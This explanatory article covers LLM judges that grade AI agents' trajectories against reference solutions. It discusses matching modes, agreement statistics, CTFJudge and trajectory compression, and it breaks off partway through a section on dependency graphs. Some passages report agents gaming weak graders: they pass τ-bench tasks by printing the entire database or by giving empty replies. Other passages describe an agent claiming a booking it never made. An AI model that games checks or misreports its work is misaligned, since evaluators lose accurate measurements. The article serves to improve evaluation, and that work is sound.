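# LLM judges that score AI agents' solutions against reference solutions: how they work and where they fail

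## What a reference-based judge is and why agents are graded with one

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that grades another AI system's work. A reference-based judge receives a prompt containing both the work and a solution that someone knows or believes to be correct, and compares the two to reach a verdict. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced this kind of grading for chatbot answers in 2023. Developers and researchers have since applied it to AI agents, where the comparison is much harder because two agents can both do a job properly and leave quite different records.

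*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, defines an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously. An agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, makes successive decisions in a loop, and decides for itself how to do the task. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and the values the agent passes to the tool, such as an order number or an amount, are the tool arguments. The record of all this is the trajectory, which *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, defines as the combined list of the user's messages, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the tools' outputs.

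The judge compares the agent's attempt, called the candidate solution, with a reference solution. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing a reference solution for every task for a separate reason, because a known working solution that passes every check shows that the task is solvable and the checks work as intended.

A candidate can match its reference in its final answer, end state or path. The final answer is what the agent tells the user when it finishes. The end state is how the agent leaves the database, files or whatever else it was working on. Anthropic's guide illustrates the difference between the two with a flight-booking agent, which may tell the user "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. The path is the sequence of steps in the trajectory.

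Working graders exist for each of these. *BAPO* (2026), a paper on training search agents, uses a judge that sees only the question, the labeled answer and the agent's answer, and replies "Correct" if the two answers are equivalent. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses a judge that compares the outcomes of two customer-service runs. The judge is instructed to compare net effects, so a change that the agent later reverses counts only by its end result. For paths, LangChain's *Agent Evals*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes both a program that matches tool calls mechanically and an LLM judge that can take a reference trajectory but does not need one.

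### A refund and three candidates

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a 60-dollar kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent has tools for looking up orders, reading the shop's refund policy, verifying customers' identities, and moving money. The reference solution has four steps: look up the order, check the refund policy, verify the customer's identity, and issue the refund. At the end, the shop's records show a 60-dollar refund for the order.

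One candidate, which we call the reordered candidate, looks up the order, verifies the customer's identity, checks the policy and then issues the refund. The reference does the two checks in the opposite order. The swap is harmless because neither check needs the other's result and both happen before the refund.

The pay-first candidate looks up the order, issues the refund, and only then checks the policy and the customer's identity. Both checks happen to pass, so the final records are identical to those the reference solution produces. The agent still made a mistake by issuing the refund before reading the policy or confirming who the customer was. If the customer had been an impostor, the identity check would have come too late.

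The other-tool candidate follows the reference's sequence of steps but reverses the original charge with a general payments tool instead of calling the refund tool. This is correct because the same 60 dollars go back to the same card, the order shows the same refund, and the shop's policy doesn't require a particular tool.

The right verdicts are therefore accept, reject, accept, and simple mechanical comparisons have trouble producing them. A program that requires the reference's tool calls in the reference's order rejects all three candidates. One that requires the same calls in any order gets two verdicts wrong, because it accepts the pay-first candidate and rejects the other-tool one. One that compares only the final records accepts all three. A programmer could write the proper rule (both checks before any payment, with either payment tool allowed), but only after thinking of these variants,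 and Anthropic observes that agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not anticipate. People use a reference-based judge in the hope that a language model can read the four steps and work out which differences matter.

### What the other graders accept and reject

The oldest way to compare an answer with a reference is to check whether the two strings are identical. This check is fast, takes little compute and is repeatable, but it rejects every correct answer in an unexpected form. When Anthropic ran its model Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of computational tasks, the model first scored 42%, partly because the grader penalized "96.12" where the reference was "96.124991…". With this and other faults fixed, and a less restrictive setup for the agent, it scored 95%.

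Searching for the reference anywhere in the answer is more forgiving, but sometimes too forgiving. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that such a search can miss a "not" in front of the right words and can reward an agent for listing every possible answer. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, they found that an agent could pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks by printing the entire database.

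Word-overlap metrics give partial credit. BLEU, devised for machine translation, counts how many of the candidate's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and ROUGE does something similar for summaries. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that both depend on surface wording and so miss much of the meaning. If the reference is "The refund has been issued," then "The refund has not been issued" scores high because it shares almost all the same words, while "Your money is on its way back" scores close to zero.

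Code is usually graded with unit tests, small programs that run the agent's code and check what it does. These tests ignore how the code looks, but they can still be tied to one solution. SWE-bench and benchmarks derived from it give an agent a code repository and a description of a problem, then grade its change (its patch) with tests taken from the original human fix. One task asks for a date widget that no longer crashes on absurdly large dates. The hidden test requires the exact return value "0-0-0", which isn't in the description, so a fix that stops the crash but returns the submitted values fails. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two LLM judges to look for tests of this kind, and both judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. After an LLM loosened the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, 61% of 2,186 previously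 failing patches passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because loosening tests also lets bad patches through. On tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failing patches passed when the tests were forcibly loosened.

Tests can also pass incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports on 11,041 patches from leading agents that had passed the Verified tests. Stronger tests, which better covered the code the patches touched, rejected 2,184 of them, nearly one in five.

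End-state checks compare the database or file system with the state that a correct solution would leave. They suit agents well because the result doesn't depend on what the agent claims. They would pass the other-tool candidate. But they don't examine how the agent reached the final state, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, criticizes its predecessor OSWorld for this. They can also reward doing nothing. In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible (changing a non-refundable ticket, for example), and an agent succeeds by leaving the database as it was. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that returns empty replies passes all of these tasks and so outscores an agent built on GPT-4o. State checks can also fail correct work. In a section of OSWorld that uses live websites, redesigned pages had broken the checks for 13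 of 46 tasks, and a leading agent's score came out 28 percentage points too low.

Human experts, unlike these programs, can see that the pay-first candidate was reckless, and Anthropic treats their verdicts as the standard for calibrating all other graders. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. An agent's run may have hundreds of steps, and *OSWorld-Pro* says many researchers have turned to LLM judges because of the cost of having people read such runs.

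An LLM judge takes the place of the human reader and accepts any answer it recognizes as equivalent to the reference, including "96.12" and "Your money is on its way back". This flexibility also leads to strange errors. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, accepted an empty reply as correct when the reference answer was "N/A". NAAIMES and Anthropic give similar practical advice. They recommend grading with a program where possible, using an LLM judge with a detailed rubric (written criteria that define each score) elsewhere, and checking the judge against human verdicts.

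Anthropic adds that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. That is good advice for the reordered and other-tool candidates, but not for the pay-first candidate, whose mistake is in the path. Anthropic's own sketch of a refund task checks that the refund went through, but it also checks part of the path by requiring certain tool calls, including an identity check.

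### The judge as a function

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define an LLM judge with a fixed context as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here *x* is the work under evaluation, *C* is the context supplied with it, and *ŷ* is the verdict, which may be a score, a preference or a written critique. *C* includes the reference solution, the rubric and any worked examples. In the refund example, *x* is the candidate's trajectory, and *C* contains the customer's request, the four reference steps and the grading instructions.

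An earlier definition by Gu and colleagues writes the same thing as $\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$, where ⊕ combines the work and the context into one prompt. This notation is clumsier than the plain function, but it shows that the verdict is text a model generates from a probability distribution, so the same input can yield different verdicts. It also shows that the verdict can depend on how the parts of the prompt are combined, such as their order.

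The fixed context also limits what the judge can know about a case to what *x* and *C* contain, apart from what it learned in training. The pay-first candidate's trajectory shows the order of the calls, so it contains evidence of the mistake. But if the payments tool reported success and the transfer to the card then failed, a judge that reads the trajectory cannot tell. You et al. survey judges that gather this kind of evidence themselves.

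Removing the reference from *C* changes the judge's task. A judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) supplies only the instruction and the trajectory, and asks whether the run completes the instruction. The judge then has to work out what a correct run would involve, whereas a reference-based judge is given that information and has to decide whether a departure from it matters.

Judges also differ in how many candidates they grade at a time. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one candidate, either with a number or as "correct" or "incorrect". In pairwise judging, it sees two candidates and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. A pointwise judge with a reference also sees two solutions, but it grades only one of them. Pointwise judging is the useful method for the refund. A pairwise judge comparing the reordered candidate with the other-tool candidate would have to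 choose between two correct runs or call a tie, and if both runs were bad, the one it picked would still be bad.

### Two kinds of error, and what agreement hides

Marking the reordered candidate wrong is a false rejection, because the work is correct. Marking the pay-first candidate correct is a false acceptance. Counting these errors requires candidates whose correct verdicts are already known, usually from human graders. The invented counts below are for a judge that graded 100 refund runs, of which 90 were correct.

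| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Wrong runs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of runs on which the judge's verdict is correct, here 88 + 2 out of 100, or 90%. However, the judge accepted eight of the ten wrong runs, a false acceptance rate of 80%, against a false rejection rate of about 2%. A judge that accepted every run without reading it would also reach 90% agreement. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong runs, the same error rates would give only 59% agreement.

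This judge makes agents look closer in ability than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 90% scores 96%, while one with a true success rate of 50% scores 89%, so a 40-point gap shrinks to seven. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the share of correct runs the judge accepts and the share of wrong runs it accepts. Here that difference is 0.98 − 0.80, or 0.18.

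Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is *p<sub>o</sub>*, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if the judge accepted and rejected runs at random in the same proportions. In the table the judge accepts 96% of runs and 90% are correct, so *p<sub>e</sub>* = 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.868. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. *AdversaBench* (2026) cites the common reading that values from 0.6 to 0.8 are moderate and values above 0.8 are strong, by which this judge is poor despite its 90% agreement.

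Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured 21 judges on both raw agreement and kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, a judge with about 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of that gap, since with two equally common labels the correction alone would bring 85% down to 0.70. Ties presumably account for much of the rest, because the agreement figure leaves out every comparison that the human graders called a tie. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is the right choice and there are no ties, the gap averaged about ten percentage points.

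Kappa is also unreliable when nearly all runs carry the same label, because expected agreement is then close to 1 and a handful of cases decides the result. Suppose that two of 100 runs are wrong, and the judge accepts both and rejects one correct run. Its verdict is right for 97 runs, but its kappa is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports this pattern for judges of coding agents. One of them, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on whether an agent had broken the rules on reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred, despite high raw agreement. Those two low values are weak evidence of how well the judge detects such violations, because it had so few to catch.

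Collot and colleagues go further and argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the right verdicts are known. They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on each class. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 responses violated a rule. The first judge caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses; the second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has higher raw accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, because it misses only 20 violations while the second misses 36.

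## What the judge is given and how it produces a score

Before the judge runs, someone prepares the reference solution, and a program or another language model shortens the agent's trajectory. Both go into a prompt with the grading instructions. The judge compares the two solutions and writes a verdict or a set of scores, and a final calculation combines many of these outputs into the benchmark's score. Errors can enter at every step, and the judge usually cannot correct errors made before it receives the prompt.

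### Preparing the reference

The simplest reference is a short answer such as a date or a name. *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) generates hard questions for training search agents and gives its judge a list of acceptable answers, any of which earns full credit.

Work that consists of actions takes more preparation to grade. *SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent that drafts replies to a cloud provider's customers. It compares the drafts with replies that support engineers sent in past cases. The engineers' replies contain greetings and closing remarks unrelated to the solution, and different engineers often gave divergent or even contradictory answers to similar problems. A draft that follows one engineer's solution may therefore fail when compared with another's.

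An expert's account of a long task must be divided into steps before a judge can compare it with a trajectory, and a list of steps leaves out information. The four steps in the refund reference, for example, don't show that the two checks could be done in either order but the payment had to come after both. Unless the reference includes this, the judge has to infer it.

### Shortening the trajectory

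Agents leave long records of their runs, called trajectories. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one set of 44 failed runs in which the average trajectory had about 83,000 characters and the longest had 360,899. The paper's system shortens each trajectory to 50,000 characters and then calls a judge once. To do this, a program rewrites bulky tool outputs in a more compact format and replaces repeated text with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. If the trajectory is still too long, the program trims the longest outputs, starting with steps that look normal and leaving those that look like warnings or errors until last. It normally keeps the order of the steps and the input to each one.

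How well this works depends on which errors the program can recognize. On their own, the warning and error markers flagged 57% of the failed runs in that set, and 31% of 29 failed customer-service runs. The pay-first candidate from the refund example would get no markers, because all its tool calls succeed. Phan and colleagues' method would at least keep the order of the calls, which is the only evidence of the mistake. A looser summary, such as "the agent verified the customer, checked the policy and refunded the order", would remove that evidence.

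Adding the judge raised detection on the customer-service runs to between 72% and 90%, depending on the model. But all the runs had failed, so these figures don't show how often the judge would find fault with a good run. The judge also worked without a reference solution.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a paper on finding the critical error in a long run, prompts a model to compress each step into three versions of different lengths. Even the shortest must keep certain content, including prohibitions, preconditions ("must do Y first"), plans and if-then rules. This list is a useful guide to what summaries tend to drop. A precondition, for example, takes only a few words in a trajectory, so a summarizer that selects content by length will easily lose it.

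A summary can also contain things that never happened. *Compress-Distill* (2026), which shortens models' reasoning for use as training data, has a separate judge rate whether the original supports every claim in the shortened version and whether the essential steps are still there. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) tested whether judges could tell which of 300 entries from agents' summaries of their own work had a source in the run. When one judge accepted an entry, it was right 97% of the time, but it recognized only 64% of the entries that had a source. Deleting every entry it rejected would therefore remove about a third of the genuine ones.

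A summarizer that sees the reference may also write its opinion of the agent's work into the summary. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) gives its summarizer the reference patch to help it find the relevant files, and instructs it to describe observable actions without inferring whether they were correct. Those summaries feed a statistical model that predicts benchmark scores, but the precaution makes as much sense when the summaries go to a judge.

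*OSWorld-Pro* instead sends the whole trajectory in a single request without shortening it. The request can include hundreds of screenshots totaling 500 megabytes, and this worked only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Other judges see only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi (2026) found in *trajectory-judge* that such a judge cannot tell faulty runs from clean ones when the fault leaves the reply unchanged.

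Comparing the judge with human graders may not reveal that evidence is missing from the judge's input. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools and images, three experts graded 100 trajectories with exactly the information the judge had. This fairly tests how well the judge interprets its input. But if the input omits the evidence of a mistake, the experts and the judge will both miss the mistake and still agree.

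### Asking whether two answers are equivalent

The prompt contains the task, the reference and the candidate, usually with labels that mark where each begins and ends. The order of these parts can affect the verdict, as a later section describes. The instructions come in roughly three kinds, depending on whether the judge has to check that the answers are equivalent, check that the actions match, or rate the whole solution.

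*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt for judging equivalence. The judge must mark the candidate correct only if its final answer means the same as the reference, with respect to the question. It must ignore the candidate's reasoning, use no outside knowledge and finish with "True" or "False". In the paper's tests with models from two families, letting the judge reason before its verdict did not improve accuracy, and increasing model size beyond about ten billion parameters helped little. These results suggest that comparing two short answers is easy for a language model, but they don't show that comparing two trajectories is.

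Xu and colleagues divide the same job into stages. Their judge first copies out the candidate's final answer, or writes "None" if there isn't one. It then explains any meaningful difference from the listed answers before answering "yes" or "no". It must not try to solve the problem itself or argue for an answer that isn't on the list. These restrictions keep the judge from replacing a correct reference with its own mistake, but the judge will also enforce a wrong reference.

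Even this careful prompt contains conflicting instructions. It allows the candidate to miss a minor point if both answers evidently refer to the same thing, but it also requires "no" for any inconsistency, ambiguity or lack of equivalence. If the reference is "12 March 1998" and the agent answers "March 1998", the judge could accept the answer under the first instruction or reject it under the second, because the prompt doesn't specify which takes priority.

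For the refund, an equivalence judge would look at the agent's last message. All three candidates correctly report a $60 refund, so it would accept all three, including the one that paid before checking.

### Extracting the core action

Liu and colleagues' judge receives a summary of the whole case, including how it was eventually resolved, then the conversation so far, the human engineer's reply and the agent's reply. The judge is instructed to extract the core action from the engineer's reply, leaving out the pleasantries, and compare the agent's action with it. For instance, if the engineer asked for a domain name, the agent's reply should ask for it too, but the wording can differ.

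The judge chooses among three verdicts. "Consistent" means that the core actions match, or that the agent's reply solves the problem in another way that fits the eventual resolution (alternative methods are discussed below). "Partially consistent" covers replies that go in the right direction but lack key details, as well as correct replies that are padded or less direct than the engineer's. "Inconsistent" covers replies that contain factual errors, are irrelevant or fail to ask for information that the engineer requested. It also covers replies that reveal that the writer is an AI, even if they are technically perfect.

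The score changes noticeably with the weight given to the middle verdict. Liu and colleagues report a strict rate, which counts only consistent replies, and a lenient rate, which also counts partially consistent ones. In one of their five support areas, the same agent scored 62.5% on the strict measure and 72.7% on the lenient one.

The judge must write a reason, then the verdict, and then the two core actions. Because a language model writes its text in order, core actions that appear after the verdict cannot have contributed to it. The judge may extract them while writing its reason, but the format doesn't require this. Xu and colleagues' format is safer in this respect because the extracted answer comes first.

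Liu and colleagues found that their judge agreed with the consensus of two experts over 90% of the time. They do not report the sample size or the number of errors in each direction, so the judge could still accept most bad replies.

In the refund example, the result would depend on which core action the judge extracted. If it extracted "refund the customer", the pay-first candidate would pass. If it extracted "refund the customer after checking the policy and the customer's identity", that candidate would fail and the other two would pass, which is the right result.

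### CTFJudge: rating a whole solution

The third kind of instruction asks for ratings on several dimensions. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) introduced CTFJudge, a good example to follow in full because it includes every step described so far. CTFJudge grades agents on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver has to recover hidden text called the flag. A program can easily check whether an agent has found the flag, but Shao and colleagues also wanted to know how far the unsuccessful agents had got and how well the successful ones had worked.

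CTFJudge uses one reference per task, a write-up by an expert or by the challenge's author. The write-up explains the solution in order, with code, tools and remarks on strategy and pitfalls. CTFJudge consists of three LLM agents. The first turns the write-up into numbered steps, each with a description, the key actions and the commands. The second does the same for the trajectory of the agent being tested. The third compares the two summaries, so its only information about the run comes from the second agent's summary.

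It rates six factors:

- vulnerability understanding, or whether the agent identified the weakness in the target
- reconnaissance thoroughness, or how well it gathered information first
- exploitation methodology, or the quality of its plan for using the weakness
- technical accuracy, or whether it carried out its commands correctly
- efficiency of approach
- adaptability to unexpected results

The judge also writes a comparison of the two solutions and, if the run failed, names the main cause. Shao and colleagues ran the judge on Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a temperature of 0.1, a low setting that limits randomness in the model's choice of words. They warn that changing how the prompt describes the criteria "can drastically alter scores", so they stress the same six factors in the prompt each time.

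A weighted sum turns the ratings into a single number, the CTF Competency Index:

$$\mathrm{CCI}(T,G) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i(T,G), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Here *T* is the summary of the agent's trajectory and *G* is the expert's solution. *F<sub>i</sub>*(*T*, *G*) is the rating on factor *i*, between 0 and 1, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that factor's weight. Shao and colleagues give all six factors the same weight, 1/6, so the index is the average rating.

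The table shows this calculation for three invented runs. One follows the write-up closely and loses a little for efficiency and adaptability. Another is just as good but uses a valid method that isn't in the write-up, and the judge gives it 0.4 for methodology. The last has a perfect plan but gets every command wrong.

| Factor | Close to the write-up | Valid but different method | Wrong commands |
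|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability understanding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reconnaissance thoroughness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploitation methodology | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Technical accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Efficiency of approach | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Adaptability | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Index** | **0.933** | **0.833** | **0.833** |

The different method lowers the agent's score by 0.6 on one factor and therefore by 0.1 on the index, which puts a working solution level with one that could not have worked. The size of this penalty depends on the weights. If the methodology factor were dropped and the other five weighted equally, the two working solutions would tie at 0.92 and the broken one would fall to 0.80.

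Shao and colleagues justify equal weights by saying that finding a flag requires competence in each activity. This is a reason to doubt that a sum is the right formula, because in a sum, high ratings on five factors make up for a zero on the sixth. If every competence is necessary, the lowest rating or the product of the ratings would be a better summary, since either would give the run with the wrong commands a zero.

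It is also unclear how much the judge distinguishes between the six factors. Shao and colleagues present three case studies, and in each, all six ratings are identical. One successful run gets 1.0 on every factor even though it took two stages where the expert took four, so the judge did not automatically penalize a different number of steps. A run that made no real progress gets 0.0 on every factor. The third run gets 0.75 on every factor for a task the agent did not solve, because the agent did most of the work but its environment prevented the final step. When all six ratings are the same, the index equals that rating whatever the weights are, so rating six factors adds no information beyond a single rating.

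Three cases are few, and the average ratings for methodology, efficiency and adaptability were much lower on failed runs, while those for reconnaissance and vulnerability understanding differed little. Shao and colleagues conclude that the index separates success from failure and shows where a run went wrong. The separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the summarizer is instructed to report the discovery of the flag, so the judge can know whether the agent succeeded when it rates the factors.

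### A higher index with fewer solved tasks

Shao and colleagues tested seven models on 50 challenges. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, yet Pro had the higher average index. The researchers attribute this to Pro's more structured and human-like reasoning, especially in exploitation and adaptability, and describe Flash as less systematic. They argue that the number of solved tasks doesn't show these differences, since an agent can reach a flag by brute force. This is plausible, and it would matter to anyone who wants an agent whose successes carry over to new problems.

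But the index compares every run with one expert's write-up. The same result would appear if Pro's runs simply looked more like those write-ups. A model can solve many tasks and still lose points on methodology each time it finds the flag by a valid route the expert didn't take. The paper describes Pro's reasoning as "human-aligned", which fits both explanations.

Partial credit could produce the reversal even if both models' successful runs scored the same. Suppose, using invented averages, that both models average 0.9 on the tasks they solve, but Pro averages 0.7 on its 26 failures, because it often gets close, while Flash averages 0.4 on its 18. Pro's overall index is then (24 × 0.9 + 26 × 0.7) / 50, or about 0.80, and Flash's is (32 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.4) / 50, or 0.72. Pro would have the higher index without doing better work on the tasks it solves.

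Comparing the models only on tasks that both solved would remove the effect of partial credit. Experts could also rate the runs without seeing the write-up, which would separate good reasoning from resemblance to the write-up. Shao and colleagues report neither analysis. They also don't report how well CTFJudge agrees with human graders on any of the six factors, so there is no evidence on whether a low methodology rating tends to reflect a poor method or an unfamiliar one. Until there is, the resemblance explanation deserves at least as much weight as theirs, because it follows directly from how the index works.

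*LiveMCP-101* (2025), a benchmark of agents that use many different tools, also made this kind of check by having experts grade the work of six models with the judge's rubric. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes near misses less than large disagreements, was above 0.85 for the agents' results and above 0.78 for their trajectories. Judges can therefore agree well with people about trajectories, at least when both follow the same rubric, but this result doesn't show that a judge with other criteria and tasks would agree as well.

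### Combining verdicts

CTFJudge averages over factors. Other systems combine verdicts on parts of a task, or repeated verdicts on the same work.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) divides each task into subgoals, has a judge decide on each one separately, and takes a majority vote over repeated judgments. For one agent, on 20 samples with 73 subgoals, kappa between the judge and a human rater was 0.84 to 0.92. This is high, but the researchers raised it by counting ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge. Judging subgoals separately keeps each failure visible. If "verify the customer before paying" is a subgoal, the pay-first candidate fails it, and a rule that requires every subgoal will reject the run. An average over four subgoals would still give the run 75% if it passed the other three.

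*AgentLTL* (2026), a paper on checking whether agents follow procedures, samples a yes-or-no judge five times at a temperature of 0.7 and accepts if the average is above one half, which requires at least three yes votes. If each vote had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. Voting reduces random errors, but it makes things worse when the judge is usually wrong about a particular case. If each vote on the pay-first candidate had an 80% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 94% of the time.

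### A small trained matcher in place of a large judge

A large judge may be unnecessary when the only question is whether two final answers are equivalent. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a much smaller model for this task, a 210-million-parameter encoder, which reads a whole text at once and does not generate text. Given a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, it estimates the probability that the candidate is correct. The answer counts as correct if that probability is above 0.5.

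The researchers trained the matcher on about a million examples, with answers from 36 language models, using 20 hours of GPU time. A much larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labeled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference. The researchers then tested the matcher on 15 benchmarks against a conventional program, which looks for the words "Final answer:" and uses fixed rules to compare the text after them with the reference. The table shows how often each method agreed with Nemotron's labels.

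| Type of question | Conventional program | Program, with matcher as backup | Matcher without the question | Matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Answer found in a given text | 73.0% | 75.2% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% | 93.9% |

The conventional program distorted comparisons between models as well as absolute scores. On multiple-choice questions, it moved Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. Using the matcher only when the program could not find an answer helped little, because many of the program's errors occur after it has found the answer, when it compares that answer too rigidly with the reference. Removing the question from the matcher's input made almost no difference in multiple choice and mathematics, but it lowered accuracy by five percentage points where the answer came from a text,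 because whether two phrases are equivalent there often depends on the question.

The matcher performed about as well as general-purpose judges up to 70 times its size. Compared with Qwen-3 14B, for example, it scored higher on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark (89.3% to 81.1%), and slightly lower on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (93.5% to 95.3%). It takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. Training for this exact task seems to matter more than size. Before training on the matcher's data, a model with 600 million parameters agreed with the labels on about 50% of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After training, it agreed on 98%.

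The comparison favors the matcher somewhat, because it learned from Nemotron's labels and the test uses Nemotron's labels too. It could gain points by picking up that model's habits. To see how good the labels were, 11 people graded 3,212 answers and agreed with Nemotron on 97.5%. Of the 80 disagreements, about a third involved ambiguous answers, and plain reading errors were about as common among the people as in the model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a formula for estimating the matcher's accuracy against human labels:

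$$A_H = (2\rho - 1)A_S + 1 - \rho$$

*A<sub>S</sub>* is the accuracy against Nemotron's labels, and *ρ* is the rate at which those labels match human ones. The formula adds the cases where the matcher and Nemotron are both right to those where the matcher disagrees with a wrong label. It assumes that the matcher is equally likely to agree with Nemotron whether or not Nemotron is right. For multiple choice, 97.7% becomes 0.95 × 0.977 + 0.025, or about 95.3%. The same correction lowers the conventional program's accuracy from 88.8% to about 86.9%, so the matcher keeps most of its lead.

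A small matcher is therefore a sensible choice for agent tasks that end in a short, checkable answer, as many search tasks do. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested theirs mainly in English and only on questions with objectively verifiable answers, leaving code and open-ended writing to future work. They also trained it to judge only the final answer, so a matcher of this kind would be as likely to pass the pay-first refund as the reordered one.

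## Reordered steps and changed tool arguments

Distinguishing the pay-first refund from the reordered one requires comparing their paths. That comparison needs one rule for when a different order of steps matters and another for when a different tool argument matters. Toolkits for building agents offer simple versions of both.

### Matching modes

LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes four modes for matching an agent's tool calls against a reference trajectory: strict, unordered, subset and superset. *Evaluation Criteria*, from the documentation of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes three, with names in capitals. The table sorts the modes by what they require. Its last column applies each mode to the refund, whose four calls can occur in 24 orders.

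| What the mode requires | Name | Refund orders it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The same calls in the same order, with no extras | strict, EXACT | 1 |
| All the reference's calls in the same order, with extras allowed | IN_ORDER | 1 |
| The same calls in any order, with no extras | unordered | 24 |
| All the reference's calls in any order, with extras allowed | superset, ANY_ORDER | 24 |
| No calls beyond those in the reference, though some may be missing | subset | 24 |

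Despite their similar names, "unordered" forbids extra calls and ANY_ORDER allows them, so a developer who moves a test from one toolkit to the other may change what the test accepts. Strict mode also compares the sequence of messages, but their wording can differ.

LangChain's *AgentEvals* package recommends strict mode for cases such as a policy lookup that must come before an authorization. The refund is such a case, but strict mode rejects the reordered candidate as well as the one that pays first. The package's README illustrates unordered mode with an agent that retrieves the company's policy at some point before authorizing money for a pizza party. Unordered mode doesn't check that order, so an agent that authorized the money first would also pass.

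Allowing extra calls is also a problem when those calls have effects. Suppose an agent looks up the order, issues a refund, checks the policy, verifies the customer and issues a second refund. The reference's four calls all occur in the right order, so IN_ORDER accepts the run even though the agent tried to refund the customer twice.

Giving an LLM judge these modes does not solve the problem by itself. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* describes a judge that can call exact, in-order and any-order matchers as tools while it applies a written rubric. A sample rubric there gives 1.0 for the right sequence, 0.5 for the right tools in the wrong order, and 0.0 for wrong tools or missing steps. A judge that applied those scores literally to the refund would give 0.5 to both the reordered candidate and the pay-first one, and 0.0 to the other-tool candidate, which is correct.

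### A reference as a set of dependencies

None of the modes accepts the right set of orders, because a sequence contains more ordering than the task requires. The alternative is to write down only the requirements. Let *E* be a set of pairs (*a*, *b*), each meaning that step *a* must finish before step *b* starts. An order of steps is valid if

$$\mathrm{pos}(a) < \mathrm{pos}(b) \quad \text{for every } (a,b) \in E,$$

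where pos(*a*) is the position of step *a* in the run. Drawn as a diagram, with steps as points and pairs as arrows, this is a directed acyclic graph, "acyclic" because no chain of arrows leads back to where it started.

The refund has three such pairs. The policy check needs the order lookup, since the agent has to know what the customer bought. The refund needs the policy check and it needs the identity check. The refund must therefore come last and the lookup must come before the policy check, while the identity check can take any of the first three places. That leaves three valid orders:

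- lookup, policy, identity, refund (the reference)
- lookup, identity, policy, refund (the reordered candidate)
- identity, lookup, policy, refund

Strict matching accepts one of these three and wrongly rejects two. Unordered matching accepts all three along with 21 orders that break a requirement.

A program can check the pairs without any reference trajectory. *Cutscene Agent* (2026), which tests agents that build animated 3D scenes, calls its version dependency compliance:

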